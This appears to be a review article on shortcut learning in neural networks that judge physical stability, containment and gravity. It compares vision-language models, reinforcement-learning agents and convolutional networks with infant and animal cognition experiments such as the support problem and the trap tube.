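# Shortcut learning in neural networks that judge physical support, containment and gravity

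## Support, containment and gravity, and the visual cues that can replace them

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to look at a scene and tell roughly what the objects in it will do. People see that a lopsided tower will fall, that marbles in a cup will travel with the cup, and that a plate pushed off a table will drop. Researchers train neural networks to make such judgements from images and video, and the networks often score well. A network with a good score may have learned the physical arrangement that decides the outcome, or a visible feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such a feature shortcut learning, and it goes unnoticed until the feature no longer predicts the outcome.

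In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), to say whether a computer-generated tower of two to four coloured cubes would stand. On 10,000 new towers of the same kind, the model was right about 94% of the time after training by trial and error, and about 97% of the time after training on worked examples. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the same two versions scored 60% and 59%. Random guessing would score 50%, and people did better than either version.

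The model's score of 95 in 100 doesn't show what it had learned, because several different rules give the right answer every time for the towers the software built. In these towers, every cube sat squarely on the one below it except the top cube, which was shifted to the left or right. One rule is that the top cube's centre of mass must lie over the cube below. Another is that the top cube must overlap its neighbour by more than half. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a much cruder rule might also work, based on a small set of pixels along the horizontal centre line of the image. Testing the model on another million towers of the same design would not distinguish between these rules. The results on photographs cast doubt on the idea that the model learned something general, but the photographs differ from the training images in material, lighting and viewpoint all at once, so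 it's hard to say which difference made the model less accurate.

### The three relations and their cues

A physical relation is the arrangement of bodies that determines an outcome. A surface cue is a visible property that correlates with the outcome in the training data but does not determine it.

A platform supports an object if the object, once let go, neither drops nor tips over. *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*, a study of the same judgement in birds, lists three conditions: contact, the right type of contact, and enough of it. The amount of contact is itself a stand-in for the position of the object's centre of mass, which is the average position of all its material, weighted by mass. A resting object tips unless that point lies above the area of contact.

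Gravity is the pull that makes an object fall when nothing holds it up. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define it in nearly those words for their tests and treat support as a closely related concept that differs mostly in how it is tested. An experimenter can test support by pushing an object off a platform and gravity by letting go of it in mid-air.

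A container contains an object when the object lies in the container's hollow and the bottom and walls keep it there, so that moving the container also moves the object. Such a container needs an opening at the top and a closed bottom, and the object has to be narrow enough to fit through the opening.

| Relation | What settles it | Surface cues that usually go with it | A case where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
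| Support | The centre of mass lies over the area of contact | Touching; a large overlap; no gap below; the colour of blocks that happened to stand in training | A box released against a wall touches the wall and falls |
| Containment | The object lies in a hollow with a closed bottom | One outline enclosing another; part of the object hidden; the look of a familiar container; colour | A ball in front of a bucket has its outline inside the bucket's outline |
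| Gravity | Nothing holds the object up | A gap below; downward motion in the image; colour | A lamp hangs above a gap and stays put; a camera lying on its side films a falling ball moving sideways |

Colour does not affect any of the three outcomes, but a network can still use it as a cue in any dataset where the stable towers are redder than the others, whether by accident or design.

A network that works from images must judge both visual cues and physical relations from pixels. The rook study makes a similar point about animals, which cannot see gravity, so any that understand it must infer it from where objects are and how they move. With cubes of uniform material, a viewer can work out the centre of mass from the outlines alone. The position of the centre of mass relative to the contact area determines what happens, whereas cues such as overlap or colour only tend to correlate with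 it.

*Infants' Understanding of the Physical World*, a summary of infant research from the University of Illinois, describes an experiment in which babies watched someone pour salt into three different containers, all brightly coloured cylinders decorated with geometric shapes. The babies then saw a pastel rectangular box that could hold salt and a bright yellow cylinder with black diamonds that resembled the earlier containers but seemed to have no bottom. Babies of 10.5 months attended mainly to the missing bottom. Babies of 5.5 and 8.5 months attended to the box's unfamiliar look and overlooked the cylinder's inability to hold salt. Yet according to the same summary, infants of 5.5 months already understand that a container needs a closed bottom, so they can apparently have this knowledge without using it in a given task. The laboratory suggests that babies start to care about function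 once they handle containers themselves.

### When a stack of cubes stands

For a single block on a table, the centre-of-mass condition is easy to apply. A stack needs it at every level. Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, a dataset of 20,000 simulated stacks, state the rule precisely for towers in which each object rests on exactly one other. The objects must be rigid and convex (no hollows or notches), they must start at rest, and the contact surfaces must be level. Number the objects from 1 at the bottom to $n$ at the top, with masses $m_j$ and horizontal positions $x_j$. The joint centre of mass of everything above object $k$ is then

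$$X_k = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} m_j x_j}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} m_j}$$

and the tower stands if, and only if, $X_k$ lies within the area of contact between object $k$ and object $k+1$, for every $k$ from 1 to $n-1$. In words: go down the tower one contact at a time, treat everything above the contact as a single lump, and check that the lump's centre of mass is over the surface it rests on. Shape enters through the size of that surface. A cube on top of a ball touches it at practically a single point, so Groth and colleagues count such towers as unstable however neatly someone lines up the pieces.

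Two small towers show what the rule does that simpler rules don't. Each has three equal cubes, one unit wide, shifted only left or right. The base is centred at 0, so it extends from −0.5 to 0.5.

In the first tower, each upper cube sits 0.4 to the right of the one below, so the middle cube is at 0.4 and the top cube at 0.8. Every neighbouring pair overlaps by 60%, so a person checking the joints one by one would find nothing wrong. The top cube is stable on the middle one, but the two upper cubes together have their centre of mass at (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6, which is beyond the edge of the base at 0.5, so they topple off as a pair.

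In the second tower, the middle cube is centred at 0.55 and the top cube at 0.1. The middle cube overlaps the base by only 45% and would fall on its own, but the top cube sits back toward the base and acts as a counterweight. The top cube's centre lies over its contact with the middle cube, which runs from 0.05 to 0.6. The joint centre of the two cubes is (0.55 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.325, well inside the middle cube's contact with the base, which runs from 0.05 to 0.5. The tower therefore stands, but nobody could build it by letting go of one cube at a time. Groth and colleagues also mention this property of counterbalanced stacks.

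The contact rule, on which an object stays up if it touches another, gives the wrong answer for the first tower. The overlap rule, which requires more than half of each cube to rest on the one below, is wrong about both towers, predicting that the unstable one stands and the stable one falls. A third simple rule, that a tower stands if the top cube's centre is above the base, gives the right answer for both. It fails for a tower with the middle cube at 0.2 and the top cube at 0.6. The joint centre of those two cubes is at 0.4, so the tower stands even though the top cube's centre is past the edge of the base.

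| Middle cube, top cube | Contact rule | Overlap rule | Top cube above base | Centre-of-mass rule (what happens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 | stands | stands | falls | falls |
| 0.55, 0.1 | stands | falls | stands | stands |
| 0.2, 0.6 | stands | stands | falls | stands |

In the towers that trained Qwen3-VL-8B, only the top cube was ever shifted. If it is off by some distance, the combined centre of mass of the top two cubes is off by half that distance, that of the top three by a third, and so on down. The uppermost contact is therefore always the critical one, and there "more than half overlap" and "centre of mass over the support" are the same condition.

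### The rules infants go through

Babies seem to adopt several of these rules one after another, and developmental psychologists have worked out the order. The evidence comes mostly from violation-of-expectation tests, in which researchers show an infant a possible event and a matched impossible one and measure which one the infant looks at longer. Later researchers adapted the method to networks, using prediction error in place of looking time. Baillargeon (2002) describes the sequence for a box and a platform in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*.

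At about 3 months, infants expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform anywhere, even on the side. At about 5 months (4.5 for girls, 5 to 5.5 for boys), they expect the box to stay up when it is on top of the platform but not when it only touches the side. At about 6.5 months, they begin to consider how much of the box's underside rests on the platform. At about 12.5 months, they also take the box's shape into account. Before that age, they expect an L-shaped box to stay up as long as half its underside rests on the platform, even when the heavy end hangs over the edge.

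Hespos and Baillargeon (2007) also give the ages for the second and third steps. They report that infants of 6.5 months expect a box to fall when 15% of its base is on the surface and to stay when 100% is. The threshold between these values is less certain. The Illinois summary puts it at half the base, while Baillargeon cites preliminary data in which infants who have just learned the rule accept 66% as enough support and reject 50%.

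Later, at about 8.5 months, infants come to accept that a box can balance on a narrow platform under its middle, with perhaps only a third of its base supported. They are no longer surprised by this possible event, but they get no better at spotting impossible ones.

Errors of that second sort are hard to explain if, as some psychologists proposed, infants store something like recordings of past events and look longer at whatever matches none of them. The proposal would explain surprise at impossible events, but Baillargeon reports surprise at an ordinary one in her work on hidden objects. Babies of 2.5 months look longer when a cylinder passing behind a screen appears in a large opening in the screen, as it should. They apparently follow an overly simple rule that things behind a screen are out of sight. A wrong rule produces predictable mistakes, so a network that follows the overlap rule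 should accept the first tower above and reject the second.

The Illinois laboratory suspects that this order depends on the data babies get. Adults rarely set things down on the very edge of a table, so an infant who only watches will see few objects that touch a surface and fall anyway. At around 6 months, babies can sit up without help and start putting cups and spoons on tables themselves, not very carefully. To test the idea, the laboratory began showing 5-month-olds a box that fell when a hand released it on the edge of a platform and stayed when the hand placed it fully on top. Early results suggested that babies could learn the amount-of-contact rule from watching alone. The summary gives no figures for these early results, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the suspicion that a learner's examples determine which rule it learns.

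Even the rule infants use at 12.5 months is not quite the centre-of-mass rule. Baillargeon describes it as the rule that an asymmetrical box can be stable only if more of the box is on the platform than off it. But an object with 60% of its weight over the platform can still tip if the other 40% is far enough beyond the edge. All the infant problems involve one box on one platform, so none requires finding the joint centre of mass of several bodies.

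The sequence gives anyone testing networks a list of successively better rules, each with known failures. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) used it to build matched pairs of videos for contact, type of contact, overlap and shape. Their video-prediction network did not acquire the rules in the infants' order.

### Shortcuts, and the items that expose them

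The standard account of shortcut learning, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but don't transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

The procedure for making training examples determines how often each kind of scene appears, if at all. This pattern is the training distribution. Researchers usually set aside part of the same data for testing, so the test images are new to the network but follow the same distribution. A network that has only memorised the training images fails such a test, but one that has learned a shortcut passes, because the cue is still linked to the answer as it was in training. To distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, researchers need test data that differ systematically from the training data. In a transfer test,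 they choose that difference deliberately.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to use only location. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. They add that the training data did not specify which of these solutions people wanted, and that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used the location shortcut. Whether a cue becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the network as well as the data, and training tends to favour the cue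 that the network learns most easily.

Even untrained networks can sometimes exploit visual cues in a benchmark. Garrido and colleagues tested networks with random internal settings on GRASP, a collection of simulated videos of possible and impossible events, and found that they could reach high accuracy on some of it by relying on spurious features. These networks had learned no physics, so the videos themselves must contain cues that separate possible events from impossible ones.

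One common transfer test is an appearance change, which alters the colour, texture, size or viewpoint of a scene but not the physical relation. If a network has tied stability to red blocks, painting them blue will reveal this. But an appearance change can only detect rules that use appearance. A network that follows the overlap rule will still be wrong about the first of the worked towers after it is repainted, and still be right about a training-style tower with one shifted cube. In the second case, the right answer doesn't show whether the network can judge balance.

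Detecting rules like that requires a different comparison, between aligned and conflict items. Aligned items are test items on which the surface cue and the physical relation give the same answer, and conflict items are those on which they give opposite answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a conflict item from object recognition, a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. An item is aligned or in conflict only with respect to a particular cue. The tower at 0.4 and 0.8 is a conflict item for overlap but an aligned item for "top cube above the base", so a network that gets it right doesn't follow the overlap rule but may still follow the other one.

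Conflict items are also rare unless someone makes them deliberately. Suppose a program builds three-cube towers by shifting each upper cube relative to the one below by a uniformly random amount, up to a full cube width either way. If the top cube sits *b* widths to the right of the middle one, their joint centre of mass moves *b*/2 to the right, and the middle cube's limit on that side moves from 0.5 to 0.5 − *b*/2. The overlap rule and the centre-of-mass rule disagree only when the middle cube lands between the old limit and the new one, which happens in 1 of 16 towers on average. A network that followed the overlap rule perfectly, without using the joint centre of mass, would score about 94% on such a test, or about 92% if the test were balanced so that half the towers stood.

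## Tests made for animals and given to reinforcement-learning agents

Psychologists who study animals have long needed conflict items because a dog or an ape can't explain its choices. They take a problem the animal has learned to solve, change it so that a visual cue no longer leads to the food, and watch what the animal does. Two of their puzzles, the support problem and the trap tube, directly involve support and gravity. In 2019, AI researchers rebuilt some of these puzzles for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards as they act in a simulated world.

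### Food on a board or beside it

The support problem comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget. An animal faces two boards or cloths and can reach the near end of each. One piece of food lies on the far part of the first, and another lies next to the second. Only pulling the first brings food within reach. An animal that reliably chooses it may know that a moving board carries whatever rests on it. It may instead have learned to pull the board that touches food, or the one whose outline encloses food. In the standard layout, all these rules lead to the same choice.

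*Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues* (Müller, Riemer and colleagues, 2014) tested 37 Border Collies to find out which rule dogs use. The test used two yellow boards on a black platform, with strips of sausage as the food. The dogs chose at random in their first ten trials. Within 60 trials, 13 of them met the learning criterion of at least 16 correct choices out of 20 or 22 out of 30. Only these 13 took the transfer tests, which mixed 12 trials of the standard layout with 12 of each of three new layouts.

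In the contact layout, the sausage that the dog couldn't obtain touched the side of its board, so both sausages were in contact with a board. In the containment layout, both boards had a rectangular hole. One sausage lay on the wood and the other lay in a hole, where the board surrounded it but didn't support it. In the gap layout, both sausages lay on wood, but one board had a 12 cm gap in front of the food and the other had it behind the food.

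Müller and colleagues predicted what a dog following a particular cue would do in each layout. The table gives their predictions, relative to the standard layout, and the dogs' scores. The 13 dogs were right in 74.5% of the standard trials in the mixed series.

| What the dog goes by | Contact | Containment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright background under the food | Lower | Unchanged | Chance |
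| Food in line with the board | Lower | Chance | Chance |
| Food touching the board | Chance | Unchanged | Chance |
| Board surrounding the food | Lower | Lower | Chance |
| Unbroken path from board to food | Chance | Lower or unchanged | Unchanged |
| Food raised above the platform | Unchanged | Chance | Chance |
| Understanding of support | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| **Score of the 13 dogs** | **72.3%** | **60.9%** | **41.7%** |

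The height of the food fits the dogs' results best. In the standard and contact layouts, the sausage on the board lay higher than the other one, and in the other two, both lay at the same level. Contact, the cue that the youngest infants in Baillargeon's studies rely on, doesn't fit, because the dogs did almost as well when both sausages touched a board.

The match is loose, though. The 13 dogs' score of 60.9% isn't significantly better than chance, but they improved over the 12 containment trials, so they were learning something new. Three dogs individually did well on containment, and Müller and colleagues suspect that these three had learned to look for a yellow background. If so, the group average mixes dogs that followed different rules. None of the cues predicts the gap result, which is significantly below chance. The dogs preferred the shorter piece of board, as dogs in an earlier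 experiment had preferred the shorter string, and this preference has no good explanation.

These layouts also differ from conflict items in the strict sense, in which the cue points to the wrong board. In most of the cells marked "chance", the cue favours neither board, so a dog that follows it has to guess, and a dog that is merely confused by the new layout will guess too. A strict conflict item is more informative because a dog that follows the cue will score well under 50%.

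Dogs did better in an earlier experiment, from 2011, choosing correctly from the first few trials. Müller and colleagues think this was because the dogs had trained by pulling a single board with food on it in full view. They had already seen the correct layout many times, so the test in effect included a training image. In the 2014 experiment, an opaque partition hid the food during training, and the early success disappeared.

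Results for chimpanzees on the same problem are disputed. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues reported in 2000 that their chimpanzees failed when a cloth surrounded the food without supporting it, and proposed that the apes looked for existing or imminent contact. In 2011 Yocom and Boysen repeated the work with enculturated chimpanzees, which had grown up in close contact with people, and did not find the same failure. The original result may therefore describe a particular group of chimpanzees more than the species. Kea, which are parrots, passed the containment test from their first session. Gaps are hard for nearly all species. According to Müller and colleagues, pigeons, marmosets, tamarins and an elephant either failed or needed many trials, and great apes were right less than 60% of the time without practice.

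### The same picture without the mechanism

*Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan paniscus, P. troglodytes, Pongo abelii) Versus Corvids* (Albiach-Serrano, Bugnyar and Call, 2012) describes experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues on cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. The tamarins learned to pull a cloth with food on it instead of a cloth with food beside it, and a whole cloth instead of a torn one. They kept choosing correctly when the experimenters changed the cloths' colour, shape and size, so they hadn't simply associated food with a colour. But they could still have been looking for contact or avoiding gaps, because changing the colour removes neither cue. Albiach-Serrano and colleagues accept this objection, which other researchers had already raised, and designed an experiment to address it.

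The experiment compared two tasks that looked similar, only one of which had a physical mechanism. In that task, two strips of brown paper ran from the animal towards the far side of a blue panel, and food lay on the far end of one strip. In the other, similar strips were painted on the panel, and an experimenter handed over the food if the animal touched the correct one. An animal that chooses by the look of the strips should do equally well on both tasks.

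In the cross pattern, the strips crossed, so the near end of the empty strip was closer to the food. In the pseudo-cross, they bent without crossing, so the near end of the correct strip was closer. Reaching for the end nearest the food therefore fails on the cross, making it a conflict item, and works on the pseudo-cross, making it an aligned one. Apes had a median score of 97% on the pseudo-cross, whether the strips were paper or painted. On the cross they scored 67% with paper and 17% with paint. The 17% is far below chance, which means the apes kept choosing the nearest end even though it kept failing. Fourteen of 24 apes eventually solved the paper cross, getting at least five out of six right in two consecutive sessions, and one solved the painted cross.

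Ravens and crows showed no significant difference between paper and paint. Albiach-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the apes, unlike the birds, had some causal knowledge of the task. The evidence about the birds is weak because none of them solved the cross in either version, so their results can't show whether they found one version easier. The apes showed a large difference, but it could also have come from learning. Pulling a paper strip brings the food along, while a painted strip does nothing and so gives the ape much less to learn from.

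In *Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem*, Mayer, Call and colleagues (2014) offered apes, capuchin monkeys and children two strings with a reward tied to the far end of each. One string was whole and the other had a 5 cm gap. In the covered version of the task, a board hid the middle of both strings. A whole string and a broken one were glued on top of the board, each exactly above the real string it matched. The view was nearly the same as in the uncovered version, and the visible gap was just as reliable a guide, but it was no longer the reason one string didn't work.

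Eight of 12 apes and six of eight capuchins learned to choose the whole string in the ordinary version. None of the animals solved the covered version in up to 120 trials, even those that had just mastered the ordinary one. If they had followed a visual rule, such as "avoid the side with the gap", they should have easily applied it to the covered version too.

One remaining concern was that the cover also hid the movement of the strings. Mayer and colleagues therefore showed six other chimpanzees the working strings for two or three seconds, then put a plain cover over them. Four of the six solved this version, although they could see no gap when they chose. But only one chimpanzee solved it when this version came first, so seeing the strings move evidently helped, as Mayer and colleagues concede. The experiment makes it unlikely that these chimpanzees used a purely visual rule, but it doesn't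 establish how much they know about strings, and six is a small sample.

Of the 12 children aged three and a half, 8 solved the ordinary version and 2 solved the covered one. All 24 children aged five and a half or six and a half solved the ordinary version, and 13 of them also solved the covered one. Mayer and colleagues suggest that older children begin to treat the glued-on string as a symbol of the one underneath.

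An appearance change alters the picture but keeps the relation, so a learner that knows the relation should succeed. Covering the strings removes the relation while leaving the picture largely unchanged, so a picture-based rule predicts success. A network trained on still photographs of the uncovered strings would probably do very well on the covered ones because the photographs look so similar, and its high score would count against the idea that it had learned anything about pulling.

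### The trap tube and the harmless trap

The trap-tube task tests whether an animal understands that food will fall into a hole. Food lies inside a transparent tube, next to a trap in the middle. The animal has to use a stick to push the food away from the trap and out of the end of the tube, because food pushed over the trap drops in and is lost. Once an animal has learned to do this, the experimenter turns the tube upside down, so that the trap sticks up from the top and can't catch anything.

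According to *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019), most chimpanzees, capuchins and New Caledonian crows that had learned the original task kept avoiding the trap after the experimenter inverted it. The usual conclusion was that the animals responded to how the trap looked and did not understand what it did.

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, point out that adult humans also sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, although they clearly know that things don't fall upwards. This weakens the inference that animals that avoid the trap don't understand gravity. With the trap on top, the food comes out whichever way it goes, so even someone who understands gravity has no reason to give up the habit of avoiding the trap. Avoiding the inverted trap is therefore good evidence that an animal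 is guided by how the trap looks, but poor evidence that it knows nothing else.

A better test penalizes the habit. Wenke and colleagues describe a modified tube with blocked ends, where food can get out only by dropping through a hole to an exit underneath. A few chimpanzees and crows solved it. In another variant, a cover hid the traps and barriers, and stickers marked where they were, much like the glued-on strings in the covered task.

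Amanda Seed and colleagues used such variants to distinguish three kinds of knowledge, each more abstract than the last. An animal with perceptual knowledge can transfer a solution to things that look alike. With structural knowledge, it can transfer the solution to things that look different but do the same job, such as two barriers built differently. With symbolic knowledge, it can use a sticker to stand for a barrier it cannot see. Wenke and colleagues based a computer version of the trap tube on these three kinds of knowledge.

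### A trap tube on a grid

The agent's world is a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell holds one object or bare ground and is shown as a single coloured pixel, so the agent receives an image of 12 by 12 pixels. The food sits between two pieces of tube wall, with the trap on one open side and the exit on the other. The agent can't walk through the walls, the trap or the exit, but the food can pass through the exit. To reach the food, the agent has to go to a tool elsewhere on the grid, grasp it and use it to clear the way. At each step, the agent chooses a direction to move and a direction to grasp. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the food within 50 steps and 0 otherwise.

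Wenke and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in which the agent tries actions and becomes somewhat more likely to repeat those that led to reward. Because an untrained agent almost never finds the food by chance, they also trained a version with a curiosity bonus, a small extra reward for reaching states that the agent's internal model fails to predict. The agent has a memory that carries over from step to step, and its input at each step includes its last action.

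They then defined three ways of altering the scene, which they call transfers:

- The perceptual transfer changes the layout. It draws new positions for the agent, the food, the tool, the trap and the exit, and new sizes and orientations for the tube.
- The structural transfer draws new colours for the tool, the trap, the tube, the exit and the ground. The agent and the food keep theirs. Every object keeps its function.
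- The symbolic transfer swaps the properties of the tool with those of another object, so that the thing the agent can pick up may look like a piece of tube or a trap.

These names are easy to misread. The structural transfer changes the objects' appearance, like repainting a tower of blocks, while the perceptual transfer changes their arrangement in space. Seed and colleagues use "structural knowledge" to mean knowledge of what a part does. Wenke and colleagues reason that an agent that copes with any colouring must have grasped something beyond colour. This is fair, but an agent that fails their structural transfer has, first of all, failed to cope with new colours.

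In the first experiment, the agent practised on only one base scene. With the curiosity bonus, it solved that scene in all five training runs, after about 102,000 attempts on average, but it never solved it without the bonus. Neither version solved any altered scene, except the occasional one that happened to be identical to the base scene.

In the second experiment, the agents trained for twice as long on scenes that combined all three kinds of change. Wenke and colleagues then measured how many scenes of each type the agents solved.

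| Changes in the test scenes | PPO alone | PPO with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual (layout) | 0% | 2% |
| Structural (colours) | 0% | 0% |
| Perceptual and structural | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic (tool swapped) | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Structural and symbolic | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| Perceptual and symbolic | 7% | 29.7% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The agent solved about a quarter of the scenes with all three changes but none of the scenes in which only the colours had changed, which is odd because the second kind ought to be easier. The agent with the bonus scored between 24% and 40% wherever the tool had swapped properties with another object, and close to zero everywhere else.

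Wenke and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but their rules suggest a possible reason. The swap covers the tool's "structural and perceptual properties", and they count position among the perceptual ones. If the swap makes the movable object one of the pieces enclosing the food, the agent can drag it aside and walk in without using a tool. The results for PPO alone also support this explanation. That agent never solved the base scene in the first experiment, yet it solved over a third of the symbolic scenes in the second, so some of those scenes must have been easier than the original. If this is right, the 40.2% doesn't measure symbolic reasoning, and this is another benchmark that agents can solve in an unintended way.

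### A colour cue or a memorised route

In the first experiment, where it saw a single scene, the agent may have learned a fixed series of moves and grasps that it would carry out whatever the picture showed. Its memory and the record of its own last action would make that possible. This strategy would also score well. Wenke and colleagues say in their general description that the tool starts in a random place, but they score the base task as one unchanging scene, where the same moves work every time.

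The agent failed when the colours changed as well as when the layout changed, so it wasn't blindly following a memorised route. A memorised route would still have worked with new colours, because every object was in the same place.

The other possibility is that the agent followed a colour cue, such as pushing the food towards whatever has the colour of the exit. That rule would fail with new colours, but it should work in at least some new layouts in the old colours, and the agent failed in those too. Neither explanation accounts for both failures on its own. More likely, the agent had learned what to do for each of the few dozen pictures it saw on its way to the food. It would then not know what to do after any change to those pictures, including a change of colour. This is an inference from thin evidence, since Wenke and colleagues mention the failures of the first experiment in one sentence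 and give no figures for them.

Wenke and colleagues trained on either a single scene or everything mixed together. An intermediate training set could have separated the possible explanations. An agent trained on thousands of layouts in one set of colours could not have memorised a route or a handful of pictures, so if it then failed when only the colours changed, reliance on colour would be the likely explanation.

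Recolouring also removes more information in this world than it does from a tower of blocks, where a viewer can still see from a repainted block's shape where it will balance. On the grid, the trap and the exit are coloured cells on opposite sides of the food, and only colour distinguishes them. Wenke and colleagues acknowledge this. With random colours, an agent may have to push the food one way, see whether it passes, and remember the result for the rest of the attempt. In the base layout an agent could still tell the two apart by position, but practice on shuffled layouts would have taught it not to. The score of 0% on new colours therefore can't show that the agent had taken a shortcut.

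Wenke and colleagues expect that, with enough computing power, the same agents could learn all of these scenes without modification. Their results are for small agents from 2019 that had limited training.

### Recoloured rooms in the Animal-AI Testbed

The Animal-AI Environment offers a larger set of animal tests in a more natural setting. The agent has a first-person view of a simulated three-dimensional arena with realistic physics, where it collects coloured balls that stand for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the accompanying Testbed, which has 300 tasks in three variants each, arranged in ten levels. Level 5 includes food that rests out of reach on other objects. Level 10 includes a trap tube, in which pushing one of two blocks sends the food into a deadly zone.

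Level 6, called Generalisation, tests whether an agent can cope with changes in appearance. It uses tasks from levels 1 to 5 with changed features, such as a different colour for the walls, floor or ceiling. An agent that has learned to find food should do just as well when the walls are a different colour.

Entrants to the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, the first competition to use the environment, did not know the tasks in advance, but they knew which objects could appear and could train their agents however they liked. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, were customised versions of PPO, the method that Wenke and colleagues used. Voudouris and colleagues (2022) compared 30 competition agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks as an online game, four from each level. Children of every age did significantly better than the agents on most tests. The two groups were about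 equal at simple navigation, but the agents did worse than the children when they had to take a detour or keep track of hidden food.

For level 6, the environment paper by Voudouris and colleagues gives a pooled result for several agents and 59 children. The odds of passing a task (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were 1.77 times the odds on level 1, the simplest level. The new colours apparently did no harm, but level 6 also came out easier than levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, which supplied the rest of its tasks and had figures of 1.38, 1.05, 0.96 and 0.56. Repainting a room is unlikely to make a task easier, so the designers of level 6 probably happened to choose easier tasks. If so, the comparison can't show how much the new colours hurt performance. Measuring that would require scores on the same tasks in both their old and new colours. The environment comes with a program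 that can produce such pairs, so the experiment would take little work.

The players also differed in ways the pooled figure doesn't show. Over all ten levels, the odds of passing, compared with those of an agent acting at random, were about 47 times as high for the children and about 22 times as high for both Trrrrr and ironbar. Voudouris and colleagues also trained two new agents. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, had odds about 6.5 times those of the random agent and did better than chance on level 6. The other agent used ordinary PPO and was no better than random overall.

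Neither of the new agents provides a real test of transfer, because Voudouris and colleagues trained both on one variant of every task in the Testbed, including level 6, and then tested them on all three variants. The agents had already practised in recoloured rooms, just as the dogs in the 2011 study had already seen food on a board. The tasks were new to Trrrrr and ironbar, although their developers could have varied the colours in training.

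The tool tasks, including the trap tube, were hard for children as well as for agents. Voudouris and colleagues had given this possibility as a reason for testing people, since researchers tend to assume without checking that humans would find such tasks easy. A task that is simple with a real stick may be difficult with a keyboard and a screen. Children of that age know that a push moves a block but still struggled with these tasks, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent lacks the physics.

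## Convolutional networks that judge whether block towers will fall

People can judge at a glance whether a block tower will fall. From 2016 on, several groups trained convolutional networks to make this judgement from a single picture.

A convolutional network receives the picture as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Its first layer slides small filters over the grid and records how strongly each filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at every place. The next layer applies its own filters to those records, so it responds to combinations of patterns, such as the corner of a block. After many layers, the network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers called features. A last step adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability that the tower will fall. During training, software compares this probability with what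 happened to the tower and adjusts the filters and weights slightly to reduce the error. The researchers supply pictures and outcomes but no information about mass or gravity. They often start with a pretrained network, one already trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Painted cubes in front of a bedsheet

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a video-game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured blocks. Half the towers were stable. The software randomised the blocks' positions, the camera position, the lighting and the background, so the lighting and background were useless as cues to stability.

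The team, from Facebook's AI laboratory, also built real towers from four wooden cubes, painted red, green, blue and yellow, in front of a white bedsheet. They held a pole against the top cube, then quickly pulled the pole away and filmed the result. They used the pole even when the tower was stable, so that its presence would not reveal whether the tower would fall. This produced 493 examples, balanced between towers that stood and towers that fell.

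| Model | Simulated towers | Real towers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on raw pixels | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Simple classifier on ImageNet features | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| GoogLeNet without pretraining | 86.5% | 59.2% |
| GoogLeNet with pretraining | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| PhysNet | 89.1% | 66.7% |

GoogLeNet is a standard network for recognising objects. PhysNet is the team's own design, which also had to mark where each block would be up to four seconds later.

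Pretraining made no difference to GoogLeNet on simulated towers but added about ten points on real ones. The version without pretraining had evidently learned something that worked mainly on simulated images, which testing on simulated towers alone would not have revealed.

The change in appearance may not explain all of PhysNet's drop in performance from simulated to real towers. The real wooden cubes were slightly irregular, and Lerer and colleagues did not try to match their physical properties to those of the simulated blocks. PhysNet predicted that too many of the real towers would stand, which Lerer and colleagues attribute to this physical difference. Ten people who judged the same pictures did worse than PhysNet on simulated towers and about as well on real ones, so some of the real towers were probably hard to judge from a picture. This weakens the comparison with the vision-language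 model of Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, which also did much worse on photographs but, unlike PhysNet, did worse than people on them.

To find out whether the networks had memorised particular arrangements, Lerer and colleagues left one tower height out of the training data. PhysNet correctly judged 84.5% of three-block towers after training only on two and four blocks, compared with 87.9% after training on all heights. On four-block towers, it scored 77.3% after training on two and three blocks, compared with 84.7% after training on all heights. The team also moved a soft grey patch across each picture and noted where it changed the prediction. In the examples they show, the patch had the most effect when it covered an unstable joint or a block that kept the tower from falling.

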